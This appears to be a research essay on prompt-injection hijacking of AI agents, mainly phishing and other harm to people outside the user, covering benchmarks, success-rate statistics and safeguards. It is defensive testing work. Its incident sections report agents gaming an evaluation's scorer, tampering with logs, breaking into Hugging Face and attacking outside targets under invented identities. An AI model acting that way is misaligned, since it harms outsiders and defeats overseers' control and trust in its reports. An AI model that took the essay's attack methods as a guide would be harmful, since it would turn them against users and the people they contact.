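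### What Perplexity and the Future of Life Institute answered

Li and colleagues at Perplexity chose six questions to answer, and 4(c) was not one of them either. They sort the consequences of an attack into the traditional categories of computer security: confidentiality (someone sees data they shouldn't), integrity (someone changes data or behaviour without permission) and availability (the system stops working). They count an unintended email as a loss of integrity because the agent did something unauthorised.

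This is correct, but it describes the damage to the agent's system. The same three categories give a different result when applied to the recipient, because a colleague who enters a password on the attacker's page has lost confidentiality. In Perplexity's main example of an injection, a web page instructs a browsing agent to read the user's calendar and send its contents to an attacker. CAISI's phishing task also starts from a calendar, but the agent then writes to the people in it.

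Li and colleagues do look slightly beyond the system in their response. They note that a manipulated agent can give people false information that leads them to make bad decisions later and elsewhere. They conclude by calling for threat modelling across the boundaries of the model, its tools, its architecture and its hosting, but the people who receive the agent's messages are outside all four.

Mallah (2026) came closer to describing harm to third parties in *NIST RFI Response*, written for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on large-scale risks from AI. Mallah writes that someone who compromises an agent can impersonate its user, manipulate communications and spread to every system the agent can reach, and calls this "categorically more dangerous than traditional account compromise." That is too strong for the phishing example, since a thief with the project manager's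 mail password could send the same emails. It is more convincing for an agent connected to a dozen accounts, because the attacker gets all of them at once and can use the agent to work out how to exploit them.

Mallah also recommends threat models that trace harm from an agent's permissions to its effects in the real world. Applying this to an email assistant would require listing the people it can write to. The response adds that nobody can recall a sent message or a settled payment. This is especially relevant to third parties, who may receive the message before the user knows about it.

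A large part of the response concerns harm that occurs without any agent being compromised. It describes how agents interacting on Moltbook produced new malware and hired people outside normal channels, though no single designer had intended this. Mallah argues that checking each agent separately can't detect such behaviour. He may be right, but this problem differs from hijacking because there is no attacker whose access a defender could restrict. Putting both problems in one threat model would make it harder to test a defence against either.

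### When the attacker is the user

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it considered Chinese state-sponsored had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations. AI agents did an estimated 80–90% of the work. The victims were third parties, and the attackers deceived the agent, partly by telling it the work was legitimate security testing.

It still wasn't a hijack, because the people deceiving the agent were its users. They set its task from the start, so they had no innocent person's instructions to override. An agent that ignored every order hidden in web pages and emails would still have helped them. The relevant defences are those against misuse, such as refusing the request or closing the account. To tell misuse from hijacking in a case like this, an investigator has to find out who gave the agent its task, since the victim's identity doesn't help.

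### When the attacker steals access to a model

Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, describes a case that is easier to confuse with agent hijacking, partly because of the headline. The security company Symantec set up a honeypot, a fake AI service left unprotected to attract attackers. In the summer of 2026, the honeypot captured the full instructions for a criminal's agent. The agent was designed to search the internet for other people's exposed models and run its own work on them, a practice known as LLMjacking. It had about 74 tools for jobs such as breaking into websites, stealing passwords and managing botnets, and could take up to 100,000 actions without human approval.

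From the outside, this would look very much like the threat model above. An innocent owner pays for the computing, the attacker stays anonymous, and the targets have no connection with the owner. But the attacker sent requests directly to the exposed model, through an unprotected connection or with a stolen key, whereas in the threat model above, planted text diverts an agent from a task it is carrying out for its owner. The exposed model would have answered anyone who sent it requests in the same way.

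The owner can therefore use a conventional remedy, such as closing the connection or replacing the key. Training a model to resist planted text would do little, but training it to refuse harmful requests might help. The captured instructions included text meant to override safety controls by presenting credential theft as ordinary development work. Symantec's honeypot did not run the attacker's tools, so the case is good evidence of the criminals' plans but weaker evidence of what they achieved.

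### When agents influence one another

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an outside company, while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. No outside attacker was involved. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that the agents had coordinated the hack over several days on a shared message board that nobody had authorised.

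About 1,200 agents used the board, although each ran in a separate sandbox. In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. At least one agent concluded that another was doing something malicious and refused to take part.

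Hugging Face was a third party because it was not the user, deployer or developer of these agents. Text from some agents also influenced what others did. But there was no attacker, since no outsider had planted the posts. The agents were still trying to get a good result in the evaluation, though by means they had no permission to use. A hijacked agent instead works on somebody else's task.

OpenAI later checked how often its models think about contacting other agents while working on similar problems. It found this in 43% of a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and in under 4% of GPT-6 Astra's. Astra arguably tried to make contact in 0.2% of cases.

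### Does an injection need a human author?

OpenAI's message board test is relevant here because the instructions on the board seem to come from other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol failed the test in 52% of samples, and GPT-6 Astra failed in none. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to bring out bad behaviour, so the 52% figure does not estimate how often Sol would fail in normal use.

The results for OpenAI's other models suggest the improvement is real but uneven. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released later in September, carried out the unauthorised action in 11% of the samples in which it found the board. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, never did, though it found the board only 76% of the time, compared with at least 96% for the others. OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, run on Astra and never engaged with the board. But a policy restricts their contact with outside agents, so their result doesn't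 show what Astra would have done without it.

Whether the board's instructions count as a prompt injection depends largely on whether an injection needs a human author. The usual definition refers to an attacker, which most people would take to mean a person. But a model receives only text and can't check who or what wrote it. If a post persuades an agent to disclose its user's private information, the user is equally exposed whether a criminal or another agent wrote the post.

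Requiring a person to have written the words would also exclude attacks that everybody counts. GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, writes its own injections, and AgentWorm's copies come from infected agents. But in both cases a person started the process and chose its aim.

The definition could reasonably include a person, because a human attacker can choose a victim, study a particular agent and try again after failing. An agent that happens to post bad advice may do none of these things, so a defence that stops stray posts could still fail against a determined attacker. This is a good reason to record the attacker's skill and persistence in the threat model, but a weaker reason to decide that a post isn't an injection because no person was behind it, especially now that agents can be persistent too.

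A better test is whether text from a source with no authority over the agent diverts it to a task its user didn't set. An agent that reads a post on the board and then approves illicit access for a stranger meets this test, whoever wrote the post. Most of what happened before the Hugging Face break-in probably doesn't meet it, because the posts helped agents do something they were already trying to do.

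Resisting such text is not enough to keep outsiders safe. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking problems in which internet access appeared to have been left on by mistake. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, including by inventing identities to get malicious code into an open-source project. That fell to 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, as it was, so the rates may not carry over to real systems. But no planted instructions had told Astra to attack these targets, and it had followed none of the instructions on the message board.

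## How often do hijacks succeed, and do the tests count harm to third parties?

Attackers now rarely hijack the best models in benchmarks. In September 2026, with 15 attempts at each scenario, they succeeded 1.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1 and 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra. But most of these attacks seem to target the agent's own user. Only a few of the injection tasks that researchers have described in detail make the agent act against a third party. The success rates are therefore a reasonable guide to how easily an attacker can redirect an agent, but they are a poor measure of the resulting harm to third parties.

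### How a security test works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a framework that many later testers have used. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank, all containing invented data. The agent gets tools for reading and changing the data. Any email it sends appears only in the simulated mailbox.

Each test starts with a user task, such as paying a bill saved in a file. The testers plant text in a place that an outsider could plausibly reach and that the agent will look at during the task, such as the bill itself. The text contains instructions for an injection task, such as sending money to the attacker. When the agent finishes, a short program checks the simulated bank to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether money went to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the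 judge, because planted text that fools the agent could fool the judge too.

They wrote 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks, and paired each user task with every injection task in the same environment. The workspace has 40 user tasks and six injection tasks, Slack has 21 and five, the travel agency 20 and seven, and the bank 16 and nine. The number of tests is therefore

40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629.

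The attack success rate is the share of these tests in which the agent carries out the injection task. In 2024 it was 48% for GPT-4o, 11% for Claude 3 Opus and 1% for Command R+. Command R+ completed only a quarter of the user tasks even without an attack, so it may often have been too weak to do what the attacker wanted. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo can check whether an injection task is achievable by giving it to the agent directly, as though the user had asked for it.

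AgentDojo's standard attack has since gone out of date. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a rerun of 10 AgentDojo tasks, with four attempts per model on each task. The standard attack, which pretends to come from the user, didn't work on any of the models. Text that seemed to come from another person in the user's records, such as a friend who had sent a payment, worked better than the alternatives on every model. A perfect score against AgentDojo's own attack is therefore weak evidence that a new model is safe.

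### CAISI's experiments in 2025

CAISI had already shown in January 2025 that the success rate depends heavily on the attack. It tested agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the workspace tasks to develop new attacks specifically for this model. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the workspace tasks they had held back for testing, and the new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

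CAISI also thought AgentDojo left out some important harms. Besides the phishing task, CAISI added injection tasks in which the agent runs an attacker's program on the user's computer or steals large amounts of data. *AgentDojo-Inspect*, which CAISI released under its former name, the US AI Safety Institute, includes the new data-theft tasks and bug fixes, and leaves out some of the original tasks because they were low quality.

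CAISI examined five injection tasks more closely. The mildest sent a harmless email to an untrusted address, and the most severe stole the user's files, deleted them and demanded a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the rate varied widely between tasks. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

These numbers come from a model that is now two years old, so they are useful mainly for what they show about test methods. CAISI tested for phishing again in a later evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that these models were more easily tricked than leading US models into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away the user's login details.

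### The Gray Swan competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports on a competition that put much more human effort into the attacks. Gray Swan ran it over three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

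In each scenario the agent was partway through a job for an innocent user, such as sorting email, fixing code or shopping on a website. Participants wrote the text for one fixed spot in the material the agent was reading. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if a program confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's final reply hid this from the user.

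The second check makes more sense for theft from the user, who might otherwise notice and undo it, than for harm to someone else, because a phishing email can do its damage even if the agent tells its user about it. For harm to outsiders, the better measure is probably how often the agent took the harmful action, regardless of the second check, which can be roughly estimated from the published results. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and passed the second check in about 53% of those cases, which gives the reported 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 passed the second check in only 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action, so its reported 0.5% corresponds to taking that action in about 2% of attempts.

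The rate per attempt also understates how vulnerable the strongest model was to a persistent attacker. Participants could try many versions of an attack before submitting one for judging, and each version counted as an attempt. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants eventually succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded in all 37.

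But the conditions favoured the attackers, who saw the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Gray Swan also turned off the extra filters that some developers normally use. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. That seems fair for an ordinary attacker, but the competition didn't cover attacks over several turns, which might work better.

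Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, and its models did best. There is little reason to suspect that its involvement affected the ranking, because participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

### The newest figures

Anthropic and OpenAI reported results on Gray Swan's benchmark in September. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with attacks from the competition rounds in the first months of 2026. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reported 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1.

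The two tests used slightly different sets of attacks. Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 with its fallback to an older model, while OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on. The gap between 1.0% and 8.5% is wide enough that Fable 5.1 probably resists these attacks better, but the results don't establish that it is eight times as safe. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2, so the September figures may already be out of date.

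A bigger limitation is that the attacks are fixed. Participants wrote them for earlier models, and Gray Swan gives each developer the competition attacks on its own models so that it can improve them. This is a sensible way to make models safer, but a newer model may have learned to resist attacks much like those in the benchmark. CAISI raised the success rate from 11% to 81% by writing attacks for the particular model under test. An attacker who did the same for Fable 5.1 would probably succeed more than 1.0% of the time, though nobody can say how much more without testing it.

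OpenAI also reports an internal test with GPT-Red, in which 0.21% of these indirect attacks succeeded against Astra, down from 3.77% against its predecessor. Use of Gray Swan's benchmark is also spreading beyond the largest companies. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November for a model whose weights anyone can download, includes it among the outside tests. The report's opening summary gives an 88.9% refusal rate for harmful requests but no rate for attacks using planted text.

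Some newer tests give worse results. *LivePI*, a benchmark designed to resemble everyday agent use, found attack success rates between 10.7% and 29.6% across five recent models. Text planted in a group chat was especially effective, succeeding 100% of the time in one set of results. This is worrying because a hijacked agent could message the other people in the chat.

### Whose harm the tests count

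*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is one of the clearest security tests about whose harm it measures. It counts an attack as successful when the agent acts to the detriment of its users. In 30 of its 62 injection tasks, the agent harms the user directly, for example by transferring money, unlocking the front door or moving private files. In the other 32, it steals the user's data and sends it to the attacker. Some of these tasks could also hurt other people, since an unlocked door endangers everyone in the house, but the benchmark doesn't measure that.

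The Gray Swan competition used a similar standard. According to Dziemian and colleagues, the harmful action always had to be clearly undesirable "from the user's perspective". This can include harm to outsiders, because most users wouldn't want their agent to phish a colleague. But it might exclude an action that hurts a stranger and doesn't affect the user.

In the table below, a task counts as targeting outsiders if it requires the agent to harm a person or organisation other than the user or the deployer, such as by deceiving them, damaging their reputation or changing something that belongs to them. Sending the user's data to the attacker doesn't count, even if the data includes other people's messages, and neither does sending someone a harmless message.

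For AgentDojo and the competition, the count covers the tasks the researchers describe in enough detail to classify. Debenedetti and colleagues' paper and *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) together describe eight of AgentDojo's original 27 tasks. The second paper also describes four tasks from WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites.

| Test | Described by | Tasks classified | Tasks that target an outsider |
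|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Zhan and colleagues | All 62, by their class | None |
| AgentDojo, original tasks | Debenedetti and colleagues; *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* | 8 of 27 | 1: send a colleague a phishing link |
| CAISI's set of five | CAISI | All 5 | 1: phish everyone the user is meeting |
| WASP | *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* | 4 | 1: send a stranger a message promoting a credit score service |
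| Gray Swan competition | Dziemian and colleagues | 6 of 41 | 1 clear case: post a bad review of a product; 1 doubtful case |

In the clear case from the competition, a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review, and planted text makes it post a one-star review instead. This harms the seller and shoppers who rely on the review. In the doubtful case, a user asks a coding agent to contribute to an open-source project, and the agent changes one of the project's tests so that it always passes. That could hurt the people who maintain or use the software, but only if the maintainers accept the change. The other four tasks make the agent mark an important email as read, buy too much coffee, run a destructive command, or put a backdoor in the code it is working on. The backdoor could eventually affect the user's customers too.

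Excluding InjecAgent, there are four clear cases among the 23 tasks. The share could differ in the full lists, since researchers choose examples to illustrate a point, not to be representative. AgentDojo's remaining Slack tasks are the most likely to include more cases, because people use Slack to write to colleagues. If all five Slack tasks targeted outsiders and none of the tasks in the other environments did, AgentDojo's total would be 5 of 27, or about 19%, a small share but no longer a negligible one.

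The results for Slack also suggest that harm to outsiders isn't especially hard to cause. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack environment, far more often than in the other environments. Debenedetti and colleagues think this may be because the attacker controls much of what the agent reads there. They also found that attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing a login code. Sending a colleague a link doesn't look sensitive, so an agent has less reason to refuse. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer ones may be better at detecting suspicious links.

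### What repeated attempts do

Success rates for one attempt and for 15 attempts can look very different, and the relation between them is less simple than it seems. If every attempt has the same chance of success p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Anthropic reported a rate of 0.6% per attempt for Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in the same series. Over 15 attempts, the formula gives 1 − 0.994¹⁵, or about 8.6%, but Anthropic reported 6.5%. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, since even a true rate of 0.55% would give 7.9%.

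A likelier explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks work 4.8% of the time in one scenario out of eight and never work in the rest. The average success rate per attempt is still 0.6%. But over 15 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 52% in the weak scenario and zero in the others, which averages out at 6.5%. The real pattern is surely less tidy, and other patterns would also fit, but the example shows how a low average can hide a scenario in which an attacker who keeps trying would probably succeed.

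Other results fit this explanation. In CAISI's experiment, the average success rate reached only 80% after 25 attempts, although independent attempts at 57% each would have made success almost certain. Presumably one or two of the five tasks stayed hard. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a single attempt against an agent operating a computer screen, without extra safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts the success rate was 78.6%, where the formula again predicts near certainty. In a more restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts.

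The average across scenarios gives the user a rough idea of how risky the agent is overall. But someone who wants to attack outsiders doesn't need to hijack any particular user's agent, so they can look for the weak scenario and hijack the agents of whichever users are in it.

### Many copies of one agent

Thousands of people may run agents based on the same model, and many of those agents may read the same popular web page. If 100,000 agents read a page with planted text that has a 0.6% chance of hijacking each one, the expected number of hijacks is 600. If the agents' failures were independent, the actual number would nearly always be between about 550 and 650.

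However, copies of one model are unlikely to fail independently. At the other extreme, if they all responded to the text in the same way, there would be a 0.6% chance that it hijacked all 100,000 agents and a 99.4% chance that it hijacked none. The expected number of hijacked agents would still be 600. If each hijacked agent wrote to 30 of its user's contacts, the expected number of emails would be 18,000 in both cases, but identical responses would create a 0.6% chance of three million emails.

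The truth is somewhere in between. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, and those that had worked once against a Claude or GPT model worked again on the same model at least half the time. An attacker who had found one of these could therefore expect far more than 600 hijacks from 100,000 copies, possibly tens of thousands. Half would be too high an estimate for real agents, because the researchers repeated each attack in exactly the same conversation, while real users' agents would be in the middle of different jobs.

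The 0.6% is an average over many attacks, but an attacker can buy access to the same model, test different versions in private and publish only the best one on a popular page. Adnan Khan's attack on a copy of Cline's project, for instance, worked every time he tried it.

Using models from different companies may protect against hijacks less than hoped. The 44 attacks in the rerun that had originally broken Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, succeeded against the others at rates of 44% to 81%, depending on the model. Attacks that had broken weak models rarely worked on strong ones. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. These models are all about a year old or more, but there is no obvious reason newer ones would have stopped sharing weaknesses.

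### Why benchmark rates aren't real-world rates

These percentages measure how often hijacks succeed when a capable attacker has written the text and the agent is reading it, not how many agents get hijacked. Estimating how often hijacks happen would also require knowing how often agents come across planted text of that quality, which nobody knows. For the cruder text that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web, the success rate was only 1.6%.

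Participants in the competition knew more about their targets than most criminals would, which pushes the measured success rates up. But a real attacker can spend months on one valuable target, plant text in several places, or wait for the agent to get more permissions. The benchmarks leave most of this out, which pushes the rates down.

The rates are better for comparing models under the same conditions. If one model fails three times as often as another on the same attacks, that is a good reason to prefer the one that fails less, though neither rate predicts what will happen in a particular office.

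### What a suitable test would add

A test of harm to third parties has to include them. AgentDojo checks the user's simulated mailbox, and testers could give the user's colleagues simulated mailboxes too, then check what arrives. A program can easily check whether a message contains the attacker's link and how many people received it, but it is harder to tell whether anyone would have fallen for the message. Anthropic already uses Claude to play the public in its tests of influence campaigns, and something similar might work for phishing. But Debenedetti and colleagues warn that planted text might also fool a language model that is part of the test. It would be safer to use a program to check whether the attack reached anyone, and to use simulated people only for a rough estimate of the damage.

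Developers should also publish a result for every injection task, as CAISI recommended in 2025. The averages they now publish combine tasks as different as sending a harmless email and running an attacker's program. Separate results would let readers pick out the tasks that target third parties, even if the developer hadn't grouped them that way. Developers can publish these results without revealing the text of the attacks, so there seems to be no security reason to withhold the results.

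Testers should score how badly an attack harms outsiders separately from how often it succeeds. Suppose an agent forwards one private email in 5% of attempts and sends a phishing email to all 30 of its user's contacts in 1% of attempts. In 100 attempts, we would expect five leaked emails and 30 phishing emails, even though phishing looks like the smaller problem on success rates alone. The score should also reflect whether anyone can reverse the harm. The score involves judgement, and testers may reasonably disagree about how many spam messages are as bad as one stolen password. Publishing the number of people reached alongside the score would at least let readers apply their own weights.

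Tests would also be more useful if they reported separately how often the agent accepts the attacker's task and how often it completes it. InjecAgent does this for data theft. In its basic test, an agent running GPT-4 fetched the user's data in 32.7% of cases and sent it to the attacker in 97.7% of those cases. Almost all of its resistance came before it took the first step. An agent with that pattern needs to get better at recognising planted text. Another agent might often start the attacker's task but stop when it recognised that the task would hurt someone, which would suggest that its training against misuse still helps after a hijack. A third might attempt the whole task and fail, which would not be reassuring, because the next version of the model may be more capable.

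The most informative design would test the same action in several ways. For the phishing email, one run would be an ordinary misuse test, in which the user openly asks the agent to trick colleagues into giving up their passwords. In a second, the agent would read planted text with instructions to send an email containing the attacker's link. In a third, the user would ask the agent to send the same people a real link to the meeting notes, which it should do. Comparing the results would test whether an agent's tendency to follow planted text is unrelated to its willingness to do harm, as assumed in the earlier estimate that an attack might work in 0.5% of attempts.

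The harmless run would catch an agent that never writes to anyone, so it would serve the same purpose as the permitted requests in Anthropic's coding test. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* lists innocent explanations for many injection tasks, such as a user who might well want to send a login code to a spouse. Legitimate user tasks can also look like attacks, as some do in AgentDojo's Slack environment. *AutoDojo* (2026) reproduces these tasks, one of which requires a message to every user in the workspace. In others, the user tells the agent to carry out everything on a website's to-do list. An agent that refused all mass messages, or ignored every instruction it found on a web page, would fail these tasks.

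### Which tests to extend

The quickest option is to add tasks to existing security tests, which already have simulated offices, innocent users and checking programs. CAISI took only several days to improve AgentDojo, including adding new tasks. Because AgentDojo pairs every injection task with every user task, one new phishing task in the workspace produces 40 tests. Debenedetti and colleagues paid about $35 to run all 629 tests on GPT-4o in 2024, or less than six cents each, so cost is unlikely to be holding developers back. However, testers might keep the old definition of success. If an attack still has to be bad for the user, or stay hidden from the user, to count as a success, the tests will miss some of the harm to third parties.

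Developers could instead start from misuse tests such as *AgentHarm*, which already cover a good range of victims. They would move the harmful request from the user's message into something the agent reads, and have the user ask for something innocent. But many misuse tasks are openly malicious, so the agent would probably refuse them even when they appeared in a web page, which would make it look safer than it is. Developers would have to write new tasks that look like normal work.

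A joint test would take the most work. Its designers would need to agree on a common set of harmful actions, include requests for them in both user prompts and planted text, and score the results in the same way. *OS-Harm* shows that malicious users and planted text can both be tested on one simulated computer, though it uses different tasks for each. But a joint test could reveal how defences interact. For example, Fable 5.1's fallback to an older model may interact with its resistance to hijacking.

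The most practical course is probably to extend the security tests first and build a small joint test alongside them. Developers could get a first estimate within weeks by adding about ten tasks that target outsiders to a framework like AgentDojo and reporting results for each task. If agents resisted these tasks as well as they resist theft from the user, a large joint test might not be worth building. If they did noticeably worse, developers would have a strong reason to build one, and they could use the joint version of the same ten tasks to find out why the agents did worse.

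### Keeping real people out of the test

All of these tests try to make an agent attack someone, so the testers have to make sure the target isn't real. OpenAI had supposedly isolated the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so a test agent could plausibly attack a real target.

A simulated mailbox is enough isolation for most tasks, since no message leaves it. Tests that let the agent run programs also need a sealed environment. CAISI simulated the user's computer with a Docker container, which separates a program from the rest of the machine. UK Government BEIS's *AgentDojo*, a version for the UK government's testing software, also requires Docker for these tasks and lets testers leave them out. Gray Swan published the scenarios and the testing software but withheld most of the successful attacks, so that the benchmark wouldn't also serve as a collection of working attacks. The same precaution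 would suit tests of harm to outsiders.

Testers should also check the addresses in their tasks. The Stanford AIMS Lab reproduces a test with a planted instruction to send all of the user's unread email to what looks like an ordinary Gmail address. This is harmless as long as the email tool is simulated. If someone connected the task to a real mail account for realism, a successful hijack could send the messages to whoever owns that address. Testers can avoid this risk by using domains that internet standards reserve for examples, where addresses can't belong to anyone.

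## Would existing safeguards stop a hijacked agent from harming others?

Existing safeguards would probably stop many hijacked agents from launching an obvious cyberattack on a stranger, but they are much less likely to stop a phishing email that looks like office work. Several safeguards against misuse work by finding and restricting malicious users, so they can miss a hijacked agent, whose user is innocent. Safeguards against prompt injection protect outsiders when they prevent the hijack, but those that monitor for damage mostly monitor for damage to the user. The two kinds of safeguard can also interfere with each other. In one of Anthropic's tests, a safeguard against misuse seems to have made the agent much easier to hijack.

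### Misuse safeguards and the innocent user

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests based mainly on what they are for, so it can protect outsiders whoever is asking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same training should often help if planted text told Astra to break into somebody's server. But the harmful requests in those tests came from the user, so the figure doesn't show how often Astra would refuse the same requests from a web page.

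Refusal training also depends on the model detecting the harm, which it usually can't do in the phishing example. OpenAI's stricter refusal policy for high-risk accounts wouldn't normally apply to an innocent user's agent.

Content classifiers are separate systems that check a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic screens all of Claude Fable 5.1's traffic with a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity. Anything that seems related to hacking goes to a second language model, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. OpenAI has a similar two-step system for cyber and biological risks.

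These classifiers don't depend on who is making the request, so they should work about as well on a hijacked agent as on a malicious user's agent. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top score in Anthropic's test of whether they flag harmful cyber activity. The main limitation of such classifiers is the range of harms they cover. OpenAI's examples of restricted cyber work include large-scale searches for vulnerabilities and the development of exploits that chain several flaws into one attack, but a short email with a link doesn't resemble either of these.

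An account ban targets the account holder, but when an agent is hijacked, the attacker is someone else. OpenAI reviews accounts that reach certain risk thresholds, and can then add monitoring, restrict access, or suspend or ban the account. Banning the project manager would give outsiders some protection by stopping one hijacked agent. But it wouldn't penalize the attacker, who could still use any other agent that had read the same text.

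A ban might also come too late or not at all. OpenAI looks for patterns such as repeated attempts to chain exploits, but a hijacked agent might do one harmful thing and then return to its usual task. A thousand accounts with one incident each could all stay below a threshold designed to catch one persistent user. But the developer can compare accounts, and the same strange text in hundreds of them would be a better warning sign than any single account's record.

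Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can label each end user's traffic with a "safety identifier", which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole product. After a hijack, the identifier would lead to the project manager. It would still help investigators find the affected agent, as long as they didn't treat it as proof of who was responsible.

Identity checks may even make some hijacks more useful to attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI both give vetted security professionals access to cyber abilities that they withhold from everyone else. With one such level of access, Daybreak Blue, Astra completed 92% of tasks that involved creating a proof-of-concept exploit, up from 2.4%. The checks verify who the user is, but not who wrote the text that the user's agent reads. Security researchers' agents presumably read a lot of hostile text, since examining it is part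 of the job.

OpenAI requires individuals with this access to turn on extra account security. This makes logins harder to steal, but an attacker who plants text doesn't need to log in. OpenAI also still monitors vetted users and blocks the highest-risk requests, and it lists "compromised trusted identities" among the threats it plans for. A vetted user's hijacked agent would fit that description if OpenAI interprets it broadly.

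### Training and probes against planted text

*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) divides defences against prompt injection into those that train the model, those that detect planted text, and those that change how the agent is built. None of these necessarily depends on whom the attack would harm.

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model and train it to resist. OpenAI does this with its automated attacker, GPT-Red, and also trains the model to keep doing legitimate tasks. The training protects outsiders without requiring the model to recognise harm to them.

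The newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI are more capable than their predecessors and harder to hijack in benchmarks, so Wen and colleagues can't be right in general that models become easier to hijack as they get better at following instructions. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company that rents access to a model usually can't retrain it. The company has to rely on the attacks the developer chose to train against, which may include few that target third parties.

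Anthropic also runs probes on incoming content in many of its products. They inspect what a tool returns, such as the text of an email, and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. This safeguard, too, could protect third parties as well as the user. But inboxes also contain many genuine instructions, such as a manager's request to send the notes to the whole team. Wen and colleagues note that detectors sometimes flag harmless requests and that attackers can evade detection. A probe lenient enough to allow ordinary office mail may also miss an injection that resembles it.

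### Checks on what the agent does

A check on outgoing tool calls examines an action just before the agent takes it. Claude Code's default setting, "auto mode", combines the incoming probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. Anthropic tested auto mode on agents using a web browser, with ten attempts at each of 110 prepared scenarios. Of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1, 29 succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded with auto mode on.

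This is a strong result, though Anthropic had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Both safeguards were on during the test, so it's unclear how much the check on actions contributed. Whether that check would protect the project manager's colleagues depends on which actions the classifier flags as dangerous. Deleting a folder is easy to recognise as risky, but emailing colleagues a link is risky only if the user didn't ask for it or the link is malicious. To catch such an email, the classifier would have to compare it with the user's request or examine the link.

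Kashyap and colleagues built a defence called Argus that makes this kind of comparison. It records the user's task and watches what the agent does in the computer's operating system, such as opening files, starting programs and connecting to other machines. When an operation doesn't fit the task, Argus stops only the program responsible and tells the agent, which can then find another way to finish the job. In tests on four models, Argus had a success rate of 61.1% to 100% against attacks, and the agents kept at least 96.8% of their usefulness on ordinary tasks.

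The principle also applies to attacks on third parties, because an action can be outside the user's task whoever it harms. But Kashyap and colleagues mostly considered attacks that steal data, change files or run programs on the user's machine. Many agents send email through a remote service, so at the operating system level a phishing email might look much like a genuine one. Argus would be more likely to notice an agent that suddenly ran a program to attack someone's server.

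### Asking the user

Another safeguard is to require the user's approval for important actions. OpenAI gives Astra a confirmation policy that tells it when to pause, for example before it sends certain messages or buys something. In OpenAI's workplace tests, which had no attacker, the policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, but its rate of unauthorised messages to outsiders fell much less, from 12.9% to 8.4%. For that model, the policy protected the user's money better than it protected other people from unwanted messages. Astra's rates were already low and fell only slightly.

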